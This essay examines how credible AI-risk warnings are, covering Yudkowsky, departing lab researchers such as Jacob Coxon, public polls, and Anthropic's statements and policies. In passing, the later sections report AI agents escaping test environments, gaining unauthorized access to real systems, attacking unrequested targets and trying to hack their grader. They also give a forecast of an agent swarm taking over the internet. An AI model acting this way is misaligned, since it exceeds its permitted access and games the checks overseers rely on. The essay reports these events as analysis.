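Some reviewers considered Yudkowsky's record as well as his argument. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled that he and others had doubted Yudkowsky's decision to spend time promoting his ideas through Harry Potter fan fiction. The fan fiction drew many talented students into AI safety, so Alexander was reluctant to bet against him as a communicator. That success shows that Yudkowsky can persuade people, but a mistaken writer can do that too. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities but hardly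 defends that premise, which Yudkowsky had argued for at length in earlier years. Goertzel had doubted the same premise in 2010.

No survey seems to have measured public trust in MIRI or its founder. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which polled people who came to hear Soares speak about the book at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

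Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and the middle respondent moved up by one range.

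| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People at every level of familiarity began with similar estimates, so the experts had room to move up. They may have heard the arguments before, or they may have been better at spotting weaknesses in them. There were only ten experts, two of whom moved down, so the result could also be due to chance.

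The survey also can't show that MIRI's history made any difference. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and even before it their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Everyone heard the same speaker, so there was no comparison group that heard the arguments from someone without MIRI's past. Attendees weren't asked whether they knew of that past or trusted Soares. He was also one of the study's two authors and, unlike Yudkowsky, had never been an accelerationist. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, and others who were unimpressed may have left without answering again.

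### Connor Leahy and Fernando Borretti

Unlike Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy built AI systems that people used. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to make a free copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The group released several large models for anyone to download. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and he later began supporting ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

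Connor Leahy's work at EleutherAI gives him first-hand knowledge of how people train large language models, which Yudkowsky could not claim in 2002. But his change of mind was smaller. He already worried about dangerous AI when he was releasing models, and argued that safety researchers needed access to them. He later changed his view of what to do about the danger. His motives are also harder to separate than Yudkowsky's. While he ran Conjecture, strict limits on the largest models would have hurt OpenAI far more than his own small company. That commercial motive is much weaker for a campaigner with no product to protect.

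Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, gave up less than either of them because he had been an AI enthusiast but had not built models. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, September 8, 2026) presents his old beliefs alongside his new ones.

| Subject | What he used to believe | What he believes now | What changed his mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | People would still find work after AGI, as they had after earlier automation | There may be nothing left for people to do, and a state that doesn't need them may not support them | Thinking through the political effects |
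| Alignment | Engineers would solve it by experiment | AI's abilities are growing far faster than anyone's control over them | Newer training methods and more serious incidents |
| Control | People would want to stay in charge | People will probably hand control over, perhaps willingly | Seeing people let AI write, code and make decisions for them |

This format resembles Mark Lynas's conversion videos, which made his arguments seem stronger without clearly raising his credibility. It also lets readers accept one change and reject another. Borretti's evidence about alignment is the easiest to check, because he points to a published investigation of a specific incident. His evidence about control is mostly personal. He complains that programmers now talk about little except prompts and "harnesses", which may be true, but people can hand over tedious work without being willing to hand over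 political power.

Borretti says he changed his mind about control gradually, as small pieces of evidence accumulated, while Yudkowsky describes his earlier view collapsing in a single moment. A gradual change suggests that someone was responding to events, though it can also come from spending more time among worried people. Borretti at least names developments since 2022 that could have changed a reasonable person's mind.

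Converts are also a selected group. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and Legg had debated him, yet both went on building AI. Anyone who cites Yudkowsky, Leahy and Borretti as evidence that the arguments persuade informed people should also count Goertzel and Legg as evidence against it.

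## Researchers who left AI companies to warn about them

Since 2023 several researchers have left companies whose AI systems millions of people already use, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up a plan for an AI that nobody had built. These researchers know the companies from the inside, but they have mostly offered the public their judgment rather than documents, so the public has had to rely on their word more than it did with Frances Haugen or Jeffrey Wigand.

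### Hinton, Leike and Kokotajlo

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton had expected general AI to take decades but had come to expect it sooner. Hinton has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he risked little by leaving Google. But he had no grievance against the company, which he said had acted very responsibly, and his warning cast doubt on the value of his own life's work. His expertise in how neural networks learn is a good basis for predicting what they will be able to do, but a poorer one for estimating the chance of catastrophe, which also depends on what companies and governments do.

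Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He was well placed to know about the computing power, and OpenAI could have answered him by publishing how much his team received. The same month he joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, so he still worked for a company that builds AI, and his new employer stood to gain if people thought OpenAI careless.

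#### The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and left because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its AI approached human abilities. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them ever to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose company equity they had already earned.

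Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the promise. He lost nothing in the end, but he had good reason to expect a large loss when he refused, and his sincerity depends on that expectation, as the General Electric engineers' did.

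The agreements also made former employees' silence less informative. In the earlier invented example, a seller's silence lowers a listener's estimate of danger from 20% to about 15%. If an agreement cuts the seller's chance of warning by nine-tenths, whether or not the danger is real, silence should leave the estimate at nearly 20%. But the agreements were secret, so listeners could not know to ignore the silence. Someone who noticed in 2023 that few people left OpenAI with complaints might reasonably but wrongly have been reassured.

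Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI. His income has come to depend on interest in the subject, but that can't explain why he refused to sign. Dated forecasts let people check his judgment later, which a resignation letter rarely does.

### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic on September 8, 2026, published his warning in a seven-post thread on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic in 2026.

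Coxon accused both companies of racing toward self-improving AI and wrote that the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives toned down their fears for the press, according to posts reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). He thought a private company should not decide on its own to begin the final stage of this race, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

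Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Coxon wrote in his thread that neither company was acting responsibly, then told a reporter the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Both statements can be true if he thinks joining the race is itself irresponsible. But a reader who saw only the thread could easily have concluded that he had seen Anthropic compromise safety.

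He says that four months of his "three years" at the two companies were at Anthropic. paddo cites a report that he arrived only in July, and notes that critics put his time there at just six weeks. By any of these accounts, he spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so he had less time to learn how Anthropic makes decisions than the thread may suggest.

#### The shares he lost and the shares he kept

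Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Employees' first shares vested after six months, and he left two months before that. He could easily have waited and published the same thread in November. His decision not to wait is modest evidence that he thought the matter urgent. The evidence is only modest because nobody has published the value of the shares, and because someone who mainly wanted attention might also have chosen September, when AI was already in the news.

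His remaining OpenAI equity complicates his claim to have nothing to gain. If alarming talk raises AI companies' value by making them look powerful, he could profit from it. A ban on improving models would probably lower OpenAI's value, but it might also stop smaller rivals from catching up. The equity therefore gives him interests on both sides, but they are probably weak, since he could hardly have expected seven posts to change OpenAI's value much.

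### Colleagues who agreed with him

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", according to paddo.

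The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by these replies than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls that former AI employees had made such claims before. This time current employees confirmed the claim, though some parts much better than others.

| What Coxon claimed | How he could know | What Anthropic colleagues said |
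|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | He had worked with them for three years | Hubinger confirmed the belief, but his estimate covered the next ten years |
| The companies are racing toward self-improving AI | He had trained models at both | Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | This was his own judgment of what he saw | Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best |

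The first claim is about what people believe, which those people are best placed to confirm. Until Hubinger replied, listeners had only the word of Coxon, a departing employee, about what his colleagues believed. Hubinger was one of those colleagues, so after his reply listeners relied much less on Coxon's honesty.

The public hears mainly from employees who quit. Hubinger's reply also avoids much of this problem, because he runs the research meant to prevent the disaster and would have been on any list, made in advance, of the employees whose opinions mattered most. But he chose to reply, and colleagues who disagreed may have kept quiet, so his view can't stand for the whole company's.

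He had reasons to stay silent too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and most employers would not want a senior researcher to announce that the company has no plan for its product's greatest danger. That admission makes the company look less competent, so it is much harder to explain as a boast about the technology's power, which is how a skeptic could explain the talk of extinction.

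But the replies are weaker evidence that AI will kill people. Like the General Electric engineers, Coxon and his colleagues were not independent witnesses, since they had worked on the same systems and heard many of the same arguments. Hubinger's figure is also a personal estimate, not an experimental result, and another expert with the same information could choose a very different number.

In an earlier statement, from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki, asked the U.S. government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. The number of signatories shows that concern went well beyond a few unusually anxious employees. But a person can want such tools without thinking extinction is likely, so the statement supports Coxon's general concern more than his most frightening claim.

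### Why the thread reached so many people

Coxon's first post had 173 million views by late September. Leike's 2024 resignation post got 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about a million in two days. Leike was far more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint, so neither rank nor message explains why Coxon's post got so many more views.

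paddo credits the colleagues' replies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly says that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Coxon himself thought it was mostly timing, because AI models had recently escaped from the closed environments in which companies test them.

Lichtenberg points to growing anger at AI data centers. Polls in February and March 2026 showed that most Americans had come to oppose them, and in one later survey, 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who were already angry with AI companies had a reason to share a post accusing two of those companies of recklessness, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

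He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma.

Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the danger "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". These reactions are better evidence of influence than a view count, because politicians put their names to them. But they are a poor measure of how far Coxon changed minds. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, was already drafting his bill to pause AI development.

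### The attack on his motives and associations

Critics on the right questioned who Coxon was and who backed him. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) complained that "this random guy" had suddenly appeared on almost every television station as an expert. That was a fair objection to treating him as an authority on all of AI, but not to his account of what his colleagues believed. The article also disputed one of his examples, in which AI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It argued that hacking critical infrastructure would be very different. Readers can judge that argument without knowing Coxon's motives.

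Other critics accused him of joining a coordinated campaign, noting that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread and that three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. According to paddo, the researcher had given the newspaper his story in advance, as people with an announcement often do. Such planning is weak evidence about sincerity, as it was with the General Electric engineers' staged resignations.

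Some critics also claimed that Coxon had links to fellowships funded by AI safety donors. paddo considered this evidence thin but noted that nobody had answered it. If a donor had paid Coxon to resign, or had promised him a job, listeners should give less weight to his judgment that the companies were irresponsible. A fellowship from years earlier would matter much less, and neither could explain why Hubinger and Benton agreed with him.

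Much of the criticism concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Its donors fund many AI safety groups. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX". People who belong to the same movement are less independent as witnesses, but many joined because they were already worried about AI, so their membership doesn't show that their fear is insincere.

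#### The charge that he was advertising AI

Some critics on the left instead argued that warnings of extinction serve as advertising. The commentator Jim Stewartson, for example, dismissed fears about AI safety as industry hype. This argument applies Lee Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype to AI, and parts of Coxon's thread are open to it. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", claims that an AI company might also use in its marketing.

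The criticism that Coxon's warning advertised AI is more convincing about its effect than about his motive. He had given up his Anthropic shares and suggested a ban on improving the product, which someone trying to promote it would be unlikely to do. But even a sincere warning can make investors think AI is more powerful than it is. Whether he exaggerated depends on what the systems can do, regardless of his sincerity.

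The two accusations are also hard to reconcile, because if Coxon was helping AI companies sell their products, a campaign to restrict them was unlikely to recruit him. Some critics reconciled the two by arguing that regulation would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Some rules might do this, but the critics would have to show that the rules Coxon supports would.

Gizmodo suggested a more ordinary motive, remarking that Coxon would certainly have more career choices after the thread than before it. He had told *Wired* that he might write independent commentary on AI or work for an auditing or transparency organization. Such work would probably pay much less than training models at Anthropic, so attention seems a more plausible motive than money, especially since few 27-year-old researchers become famous overnight. But Leike and Sharma had received far less attention for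 similar warnings, and Coxon could not have counted on 170 million views.

### Tyler Johnston's study of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) questioned the motives of those who attack people for warning about AI. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts making these attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, and criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

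Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but Johnston found that each became much more common right after Coxon resigned and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. Much of the activity came from accounts connected to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that oppose AI regulation, some of which the firm funds. Johnston also found active critics with no known ties to the industry.

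The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest in light regulation did much to spread the attacks, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. A resignation that tens of millions of people are reading about will prompt many critics to post at once, with or without a plan, and Coxon's supporters surely posted more that week too. Johnston could have tested for coordination by comparing the critics with equally active accounts that welcomed the warning. Coordination would be more likely if the critics had repeated each other's wording much more closely than the supporters did, or had begun new lines of attack within minutes of each other. Messages with instructions, or payments for particular posts, would be stronger evidence.

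His figures also cannot show what share of all of Coxon's critics had industry ties, because he selected accounts that were promoting the attacks. He could easily have missed an ordinary user who posted one skeptical remark.

Johnston has a stake in the dispute because he belongs to the side under attack. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies and was subpoenaed in 2025 during OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, by OpenAI. Anyone can look up whether a named account published a given post, but his stake could have affected which keywords he chose and which posts he classed as attacks. The argument about liability law, for instance, is an ordinary policy position that someone could hold without wanting to discredit anyone.

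He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI, and says the critics' accusation applies equally to the critics themselves. That is a fair reply to people who treat funding as proof of bad faith, but neither side's funding shows whether the warnings are right.

### What the polls found

*Politico* published a poll on September 16, eight days after the resignation. The research firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. This includes 17% who chose "almost certain", 20% who called the risk "significant" and 26% who called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified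 of AI* (2026).

His headline exaggerates. More people chose "moderate" than either of the stronger answers, and a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Only 37% thought the risk was significant or worse. 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue because of the possible benefits.

The poll had no question about Coxon, and the closest one was about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. An employee who resigns may seem more sincere than an executive who stays, so these results are at best a rough guide to how people saw Coxon.

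These answers suggest that fear of AI does not depend entirely on trusting the people who warn about it. Because 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only about half thought the leaders were sincere, at least about 13% of respondents saw the risk without being convinced that the leaders meant what they said. Some of them may have formed their opinion from news reports, films or their own use of AI.

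#### Whether opinion had changed

Two older polls offer a partial baseline.

| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | American adults | Whether AI could threaten civilization | 61% agreed |
| The Argument, May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely |
| *Politico*, September 13 to 15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |

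The difference in wording could account for much of the gap between the last two rows, where fear appears to more than double over the summer, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still call the risk moderate. The comparison with 2023 suggests that opinion had barely moved in three years, but "threaten civilization" is a weaker phrase than "destroy humanity". The 2023 poll, described in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), also came out about two weeks after Hinton left Google, so it doesn't show what people thought before insiders began to warn them.

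Opinion about the issue's importance may have changed more. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in the June poll only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats, which suggests that AI's salience, or how much it is on people's minds, rose more in one week after the resignation than in the whole previous year. He gives neither the poll's wording nor the size of the increase, which could be small if the previous year's was tiny.

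The finding is still plausible because, in the June poll, many more people didn't consider AI important than were unfamiliar with the idea that it could cause extinction. Someone who already believed in the danger could start to see it as urgent after reading Coxon's thread, without learning anything new about AI.

#### Why nobody can isolate Coxon's effect

A respondent to the *Politico* poll who was worried on September 14 could have been reacting to several other events, or to the news coverage that connected them. *Fortune* reports that during the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In the days before and during the poll, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

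No published poll or experiment seems to have measured whether people believed Coxon himself. A repeated survey would help only if pollsters had asked the same questions just before September 8 and again before the executives spoke a few days later. Even then, it would measure the combined effect of Coxon and his colleagues.

### The New York hearing and rewards for whistleblowers

Coxon was still campaigning a month after he resigned. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify to the City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected, along with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic chose to send Logan Graham, whose team tests its models for dangerous abilities. Council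 members could thus question former industry researchers in front of company representatives who knew enough to correct them, which television interviewers usually can't arrange.

One bill before the council, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for reported violations. Because it would pay only when a report led to a fine or penalty, it should encourage true reports much more than false ones, though critics could still say that future whistleblowers spoke out for money. The bill would also do little for someone like Coxon, who warned that the companies might cut corners later but did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule.

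## AI companies that warn about what they build

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, whose work frightened him. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed with Coxon but kept building. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. They disagreed about how to respond to the danger, since Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable and Amodei only wants companies to improve theirs more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI have also called AI potentially catastrophic while developing it. Neither they nor Amodei have made a sacrifice as simple as resigning. They would build AI whether they feared it or only wanted to sell it, so their work on it doesn't show whether they believe their warnings.

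### The case for building what you fear

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. He told Bloomberg, according to Business Today (2026), that he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust. In his essays of September and November 2026, Amodei gives the reasoning behind the company roughly as follows:

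1. AI will bring great benefits and serious risks, and the size of the risks depends on how people build and govern it.
2. Many groups can build powerful AI. If a careful one abstains, the world loses benefits or authoritarian states get there first.
3. A careful company can invent safety methods that others adopt, inform the public about risks and show that caution is compatible with commercial success.
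4. Competition will spread its good practices. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it.
5. The world is therefore safer with Anthropic than without it.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says it works best for the leading company, but admits that the leader also speeds up everyone else.

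Anthropic's argument for building the technology it warns about depends on whether the good it does by spreading safety practices outweighs the harm of speeding up its rivals. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to find out. Rivals could plausibly copy safety practices that appeal to recruits, but they can do that without slowing down. If Anthropic's models push competitors to release theirs a year earlier, the copied practices may not make up for it.

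Anyone who accepts the argument will see no hypocrisy in warning about AI while building it. But a company that only wanted to win could make the same argument. The company could also use it to excuse almost any decision that keeps it in front, because falling behind means losing influence. Philip Morris International similarly says that smokers would switch to other brands if it stopped selling cigarettes.

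Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is not sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is convinced that a company that does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

### What changed in September 2026

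Anthropic warns so often that one more warning is weak evidence, just as another warning from the lifelong campaigner was in the invented example. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, for instance, that Amodei published a 38-page essay in January 2026 on the "real danger" of damage to civilization. *We Must Pace the Frontier* is more informative where it departs from his earlier views.

Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in the incident involving Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers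 that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

These reasons are better than a general feeling of alarm because other people can examine them. The nonprofit METR, for example, had already investigated the Hugging Face incident. Amodei's forecast also has a date, but the word "could" makes it hard to disprove. If no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, he can say that none tried.

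He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, and left the limits on speed to be agreed with others.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A company in first place has an obvious reason to like a rule that slows everyone. Its competitors would then have reason to object, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). His support may not mean much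 either, since praising a proposal with no written limits commits him to nothing.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, makes this charge bluntly, writing that Anthropic already has a marketing department called "existential risk". *MIT Technology Review* made a milder version of the complaint, summarized in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). In one of its examples, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers in a speech that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. In another, co-founder Chris Olah told Pope Leo XIV about evidence of internal states in AI models that function like joy and fear. Both remarks can unsettle an audience and also impress it with the product.

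*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and campaign group, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about AI that improves itself while pitching the same ability to investors as a core advantage. If so, Anthropic would have a reason to describe the technology as powerful even if the danger were small, which would make a false warning more likely. The warning and the pitch could still both be true, because a technology can be both profitable and dangerous.

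Some evidence suggests that AI companies' warnings are more than a way to make their software sound powerful. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the passage is weak evidence by itself. But the White House had already attacked the company by then. A firm that only wanted its software to sound powerful could also have talked about cures and productivity without mentioning extinction, as many AI companies do.

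Anthropic's share sale on November 19 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Years of warnings evidently did not deter investors. That weakens any claim that speaking out does Anthropic serious harm, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money, since investors may have been drawn by the company's fast-growing revenue.

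Other critics accuse Anthropic of understating the danger. Soares describes a television interview in September 2026 in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier he had publicly put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. If Soares's account is accurate, the interview is hard to explain as an attempt to promote the company by exaggerating the danger. A company can exaggerate to one audience and reassure another, but critics who allege both need to say which statements they mean.

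### Are the warnings a route to useful rules?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media. On this view, the company frightens politicians into passing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

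In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered the charge that month without naming Sacks. He pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

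That is a good answer about start-ups, but it doesn't cover large rivals. SB 53 makes the biggest developers publish their safety protocols. Anthropic had been publishing its own since 2023, so the law required fewer changes from Anthropic than from any competitor without written protocols. Anthropic's support for the law is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity, though the law may still be a good one. Sacks had a stake as well, because venture capitalists invest in the kind of company he said the rules would hurt.

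Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Kahn's reply addresses whether rules do harm but leaves the question of motive open.

Two months later, people who want more regulation became angry with Anthropic too, after someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that the company had drafted and shown privately to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who said the draft only turned published proposals into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz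 did not think the bill was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The draft does not fit Sacks's theory well, because overriding state laws would relieve small companies as well as large ones. It fits better with a simpler kind of self-interest, the wish for one set of rules that Anthropic can accept. Criticism from both sides does not show that the company is fair-minded, because a firm that lobbied purely for its own convenience would also annoy both.

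### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its models became dangerous before it had suitable safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's reasoning for withdrawing its promise to pause follows from its founding argument, and shows how much that argument can be used to excuse. Such a promise is valuable mainly because it binds a company when pausing would mean a large sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew it before ever having to pause, while competition was making that sacrifice larger. Experiments on corporate hypocrisy suggest that audiences judge a firm most harshly when its conduct contradicts an earlier statement of good intentions, as Anthropic's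 did.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought its policies had always been inadequate because they focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing chatbots. Her criticism is a reason to doubt Anthropic's priorities, but it isn't evidence about whether the catastrophes are possible.

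On November 18, 2026, a day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signers include Soares, the former Google designer Tristan Harris, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

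Soares and Verdon disagree profoundly about whether AI is likely to kill everyone, but they agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words. Their agreement is evidence about the company but not about how dangerous AI is. A reader could accept all of the statement and still fully believe Anthropic's warnings, as Soares more or less does.

The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and the press covered it. Some signers work for or lead companies with a commercial interest in the dispute, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Musk's company xAI for a token salary. None of this affects whether Anthropic dropped the promise, which anyone can check by comparing the two versions of its policy.

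#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. Amodei had replied to similar criticism on October 21, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked why anyone should trust the company. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, and conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. The table lists several of Anthropic's decisions, not all from Amodei's list, alongside what outsiders can verify.

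| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its Mythos models from general release from February to June 2026 while it improved safeguards | Probably much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | The release date, but not the lost business |
| Refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI | Both the refusal and the punishment |
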